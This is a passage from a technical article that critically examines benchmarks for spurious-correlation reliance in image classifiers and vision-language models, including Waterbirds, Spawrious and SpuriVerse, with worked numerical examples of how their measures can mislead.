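where X_w and Y_w are the images and labels of that group. If the ordinary network typically gives the right label a probability of 0.20 and the reweighted one gives it 0.75, K is log(3.75), or 1.32. (This assumes natural logarithms and an average over images, as the size of the published values suggests.)

| Benchmark | K | Probability ratio | Spread of group accuracies, ordinary training |
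|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 10.9 | 23.6 points |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 3.7 | 12.7 points |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 3.7 | 15.6 points |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 1.2 | 6.5 points |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.7 points |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 0.6 | 11.1 points |

The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. On NICO++, reweighting worsened predictions for the worst group, which is consistent with the benchmark being difficult for some reason other than a spurious correlation.

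K changed as expected when Bell and colleagues altered the data. It rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA and when they added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Its values were almost the same when they used group DRO instead of reweighting.

The test for the third requirement was whether a benchmark's agreement with the others fell as the difference in K grew. For each unit of difference, the correlation between method scores fell by 0.41 for Waterbirds, 0.34 for CelebA and 0.03 for ImageNetBG. Including Citybirds, a near copy of Waterbirds with the same K, probably made the Waterbirds drop larger.

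ImageNetBG failed all three requirements. Animals vs. Plants passed the first two, although Bell and colleagues built it as a control, using a cue that networks can hardly detect (whether a picture comes from Asia or Europe). Its groups still differed in accuracy, presumably because some were harder to classify, so large differences in accuracy between groups don't establish that a network uses a shortcut.

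They also tested a recommendation to choose the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. This raised worst-group accuracy by about 0.3 points on average over eight data sets, compared with choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Choosing the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks raised it by about 0.8 points. Discarding invalid benchmarks therefore seems more useful than matching K.

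### What K misses

K depends on how much reweighting helps, which isn't the same as how much the ordinary network relies on the cue. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. It contains only two groups, and they are the same size, so reweighting changes nothing. The ordinary and reweighted networks may both classify entirely by the background, and K will be about zero.

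Reweighting can also help for reasons unrelated to a cue. If waterbirds are rare but appear equally often on both backgrounds, weighting by group size makes the network more likely to predict "waterbird", which makes K positive. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the benchmark's training set, so this effect may account for some of its K. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that balancing the classes alone removes most of the difficulty of Waterbirds and CelebA.

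K also depends on the ordinary network's confidence. Two networks that give the right label probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 make the same error, but K changes by 4.6 depending on which is used as the ordinary network.

A low K can be misleading, as it is for ImageNetBG. This dataset uses the same collection of photographs as the Backgrounds Challenge, in which Xiao and colleagues found background gaps of 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes. Those networks relied on backgrounds, but the groups in ImageNetBG don't reveal it.

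K also requires a cue label for every image, so nobody can compute it for an unknown cue. Bell and colleagues found that K became less reliable as they added errors to these labels. Its values depend on the architecture, so those from image networks and language models aren't comparable.

### Accuracy on the line

Another group of benchmarks tests networks on images from a new source, such as sketches after training on photographs and paintings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, assembled seven such data sets into a suite called DomainBed and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods on all of them. On many benchmarks of this kind, networks with higher accuracy on images like the training images (in-distribution) also have higher accuracy on the new source (out-of-distribution). Researchers call this pattern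 accuracy on the line. Formally, there are constants a and ε such that, for every network,

| Φ⁻¹(acc_in) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_out) | ≤ ε,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches out accuracies near 0 and 100%. The line slopes upward if a is positive.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this pattern to the test sets, though many people took it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. They argue that most of these test sets contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation, so using the cue still helps. According to a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a suitable test set must reverse the non-causal correlation or make its signal weak enough relative to the noise.

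Bird classification illustrates what "weak enough" means. Suppose one network correctly classifies 85% of birds on any background, and another, which also uses the background, correctly classifies 97% of aligned images and 65% of conflicting ones.

| Aligned share of test images | Bird only | Bird and background |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 85% | 95.4% |
| 80% | 85% | 90.6% |
| 50% | 85% | 81.0% |
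| 5% | 85% | 66.6% |

The network that uses the background becomes the worse of the two once the aligned share falls below

(c − A_conflicting) / (A_aligned − A_conflicting) = (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.32 = 62.5%,

where c is the accuracy of the network that uses only the bird. At 80%, the correlation is weaker than in training but the test still favours the wrong network. Such a test isn't useless for measuring reliance, because one network loses 4.8 points and the other loses none. It is only misleading about which network to prefer.

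Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined the leading data sets and found that most show accuracy on the line, so only a few pass. Those that show it across the whole test set include TerraIncognita (animals photographed by camera traps), where the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.89, a collection of chest X-rays (0.86) and PACS (objects in different artistic styles; 0.81). To find better data sets, they recommend looking for events that naturally change a correlation in the data, such as a pandemic.

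The step from the pattern to a faulty test set is weaker than it looks, because the pattern also depends on which networks the researcher happens to compare. Take three networks that all use the background but differ in how well they recognise birds:

| Aligned images | Conflicting images | Test set as in training | Reversed test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 93.0% | 57.0% |
| 97% | 65% | 95.4% | 66.6% |
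| 98.5% | 75% | 97.3% | 76.2% |

Networks that score higher on the first test set also score higher on the second, even though the second reverses the correlation and every network scores more than 20 points lower on it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that some data sets showed other patterns once researchers included more varied models. A downward slope doesn't prove that networks rely on a shortcut, since networks that memorise wrong training labels can also produce one. Accuracy on the line is a good reason to doubt that a test set measures shortcut reliance, but where cue labels exist, counting the aligned images is a more direct check.

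### Failures hidden in an average

Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy can have higher out-of-distribution accuracy on a whole test set but do worse on some of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such images with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 944 and 4,200 networks per image data set, recorded which test images each one classified correctly, and used an optimiser to choose a subset where the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was as low as possible. They then checked the correlation on networks that had not been used to choose the subset.

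| Data set | Test images | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 77% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 in the subset. It stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero among the images that networks most often got wrong, so the method doesn't simply select hard images.

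The percentages overstate how many images are affected, because a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the change. Suppose that as networks improve, their accuracy falls from 60% to 50% on 5,000 images and stays at 80% on another 50,000. Accuracy on all 55,000 falls only from 78.2% to 77.3%, but the correlation is still strongly negative, even though 50,000 of the images are unaffected.

Wrong labels could also account for some of the result. A better network is more likely to contradict a wrong label, which lowers its measured accuracy on mislabelled images. This would happen with new networks too. The check on the most misclassified images doesn't rule this out, because it covers images that nearly every network gets "wrong", including the weak ones. Subsets like these are good places to look for a shortcut, but identifying one requires a further test, such as editing the suspected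 cue.

### Spawrious

Newer benchmarks are designed to control the cue more tightly or to find cues that matter in practice. Lynch and colleagues took the first approach with Spawrious, a set of 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion from prompts that specified breed, background, fur, pose and time of day. They then captioned each picture with another model and discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

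In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in training. In the easy set, for example, 97% of the bulldog images in one part of the training data and 87% in the other show a desert, and the rest show a beach. Labradors usually appear on dirt. In the test set, all the bulldogs are on dirt and all the labradors are in the desert.

In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, and the other two breeds share two more. The pairs exchange backgrounds in the test, so each background is associated with the wrong pair of breeds rather than with a single wrong breed.

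These are the accuracies of a pretrained ResNet-18 after ordinary training:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% |
| Many-to-many | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% |

A network that used only the background would score 0% in every cell but one. In the medium one-to-one set, the test corgis appear on snow, which was not the background for any breed in training. The network could therefore label them correctly by luck and score up to 25%. All the accuracies are far higher, so the tested networks had learned a good deal about dogs. The best method tested with ResNet-18 raised the average over the six sets from 63.1% to 71.9%.

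The design reverses the correlation, as required, but a low score could still have other causes. The breeds may be hard to tell apart, or the generator may draw an unconvincing dachshund when the prompt asks for snow. A caption that contains "dog" doesn't confirm the breed. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how badly models did under ordinary training and offer no theoretical explanation for the differences, so the levels don't measure the strength of the cue.

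The breeds that a classifier wrongly predicts are better evidence of whether it relies on backgrounds. In the one-to-one sets, every test background except the snow behind those corgis appeared with one other breed in training. The classifier would mistake the dog for that breed in about a third of its errors if they were unrelated to the background, and in nearly all of them if the background caused them. Lynch and colleagues examined the misclassified images and found further signs of reliance on backgrounds.

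### SpuriVerse

Large models that answer questions about images aren't trained on a single task with a known correlation, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for spurious correlations among a model's errors. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 of these errors that a spurious correlation might explain, and human reviewers kept 194. One picture shows a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, and the umbrella might lead a model to answer that it's raining.

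For each remaining question, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the images with the cue. This left 124 questions, each with its original image and ten generated images that contain the cue.

| Model | Original images | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
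|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

None of the 15 models beat random guessing on the original images, and the highest score was 35.0%. But GPT-4o had already got these questions wrong, so its own low score is expected, and other models probably make many of the same mistakes. The 124 confirmed cases are 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.2% of all the questions. These percentages are lower limits on how often shortcuts cause errors, since the procedure probably missed many cases, but they suggest a much smaller problem than the 35.0% score does.

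The filter also lets in some false positives. If a model is right half the time with or without the cue, its accuracy on ten images of each kind will differ by at least 30 points in the expected direction 13% of the time. With three such models making independent errors, the chance that at least one shows such a difference is about 35%. The ordinary questions in the last column also differ from those in the column before it, so the gap between the two columns includes differences in difficulty. New images of the same scenes, with and without the cue, would give a better measure.

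Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%. Training Qwen2.5-VL on generated images with cues raised its accuracy on unseen kinds of cue from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to consider the whole scene. The drop on ordinary questions is also consistent with another explanation, that the model may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was usually wrong in its new training data but is usually right elsewhere.

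### Pretrained image models

No current benchmark gives a single figure for how much large pretrained models rely on shortcuts. The models tested on SpuriVerse date from 2025 or earlier. On Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer measured a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% for the newer Qwen3-VL, which was not trained on the data set. Fel and colleagues measured 51.6% for DINOv2, trained without images in which bird and background conflict. These scores show that errors on conflicting images persist after large-scale pretraining, but the tests are too different for the scores to be used to rank the models.

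Pretraining affects reliance even when the architecture stays the same. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compares three transformers that were trained differently and finds that one, DINO, depended least on image regions outside the object. The classifier on top of the pretrained network matters too. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that transforming a network's features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance can raise worst-group accuracy, although on CelebA with DINO features it did no better than standardising each feature. A score for "DINO on Waterbirds" therefore depends on the preprocessing and classifier as well as the features.

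Average accuracy on these benchmarks can be misleading. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on top of four pretrained networks, using a single artificial image per class. On Waterbirds, three of the four classifiers scored between 77.8% and 78.0%. Labeling every bird a landbird also scores 77.8%, because landbirds make up 4,510 of the 5,794 images in the standard test set. These three classifiers may therefore have used neither the background nor the bird.

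It is also unclear which images are new to a pretrained model. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scale training data may already cover the domains meant for testing. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested vision-language models on the OODSelect subsets without further training, the negative correlations disappeared, and the lowest correlation was 0.62. They don't interpret this as robustness, because the models hadn't trained specifically on either set of images, or had perhaps seen both.

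### What a benchmark report should contain

To infer shortcut reliance from a benchmark, a reader needs the accuracy in each group over several training runs, the number of images in each group, and the share of aligned images in the training and test sets. Group accuracies would show whether a classifier labels every bird a landbird.

The reader also needs a reference network that had no reason or no opportunity to use the cue. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) includes one for coloured digits, in the form of a network that sees them in grey. These are the accuracies on test images where the link between colour and digit has changed:

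| Training images | Ordinary network | Network that sees grey digits |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 93.0% |

With 500 images, the ordinary network makes 31 errors per hundred, and the grey network, which cannot use colour, makes 18. Only the difference of 13 points is evidence of reliance on colour, and it shrinks to 3 with more data.

Benchmarks should separate errors that follow the cue from other errors. Park and colleagues report a network's accuracy on images whose texture and object conflict, and how often it chooses the class that the texture suggests. They also include images in which they suppress either the texture or the object. This distinguishes a network that follows the wrong cue from one that can't recognise the object.

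Authors should also say how they chose their settings. Bell and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which is common but requires cue labels. Their score is therefore for a network tuned by someone who already knew about the shortcut. A hospital couldn't tune a network this way if it didn't know what the cue was.

Finally, results on different benchmarks should stay separate. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports a warning from Salaudeen and Koyejo that averaging over data sets can hide important variation. Waterbirds tests networks on misleading backgrounds, while NICO++ tests them on unfamiliar surroundings. A method could improve the average of the two results without making any network rely less on a cue.
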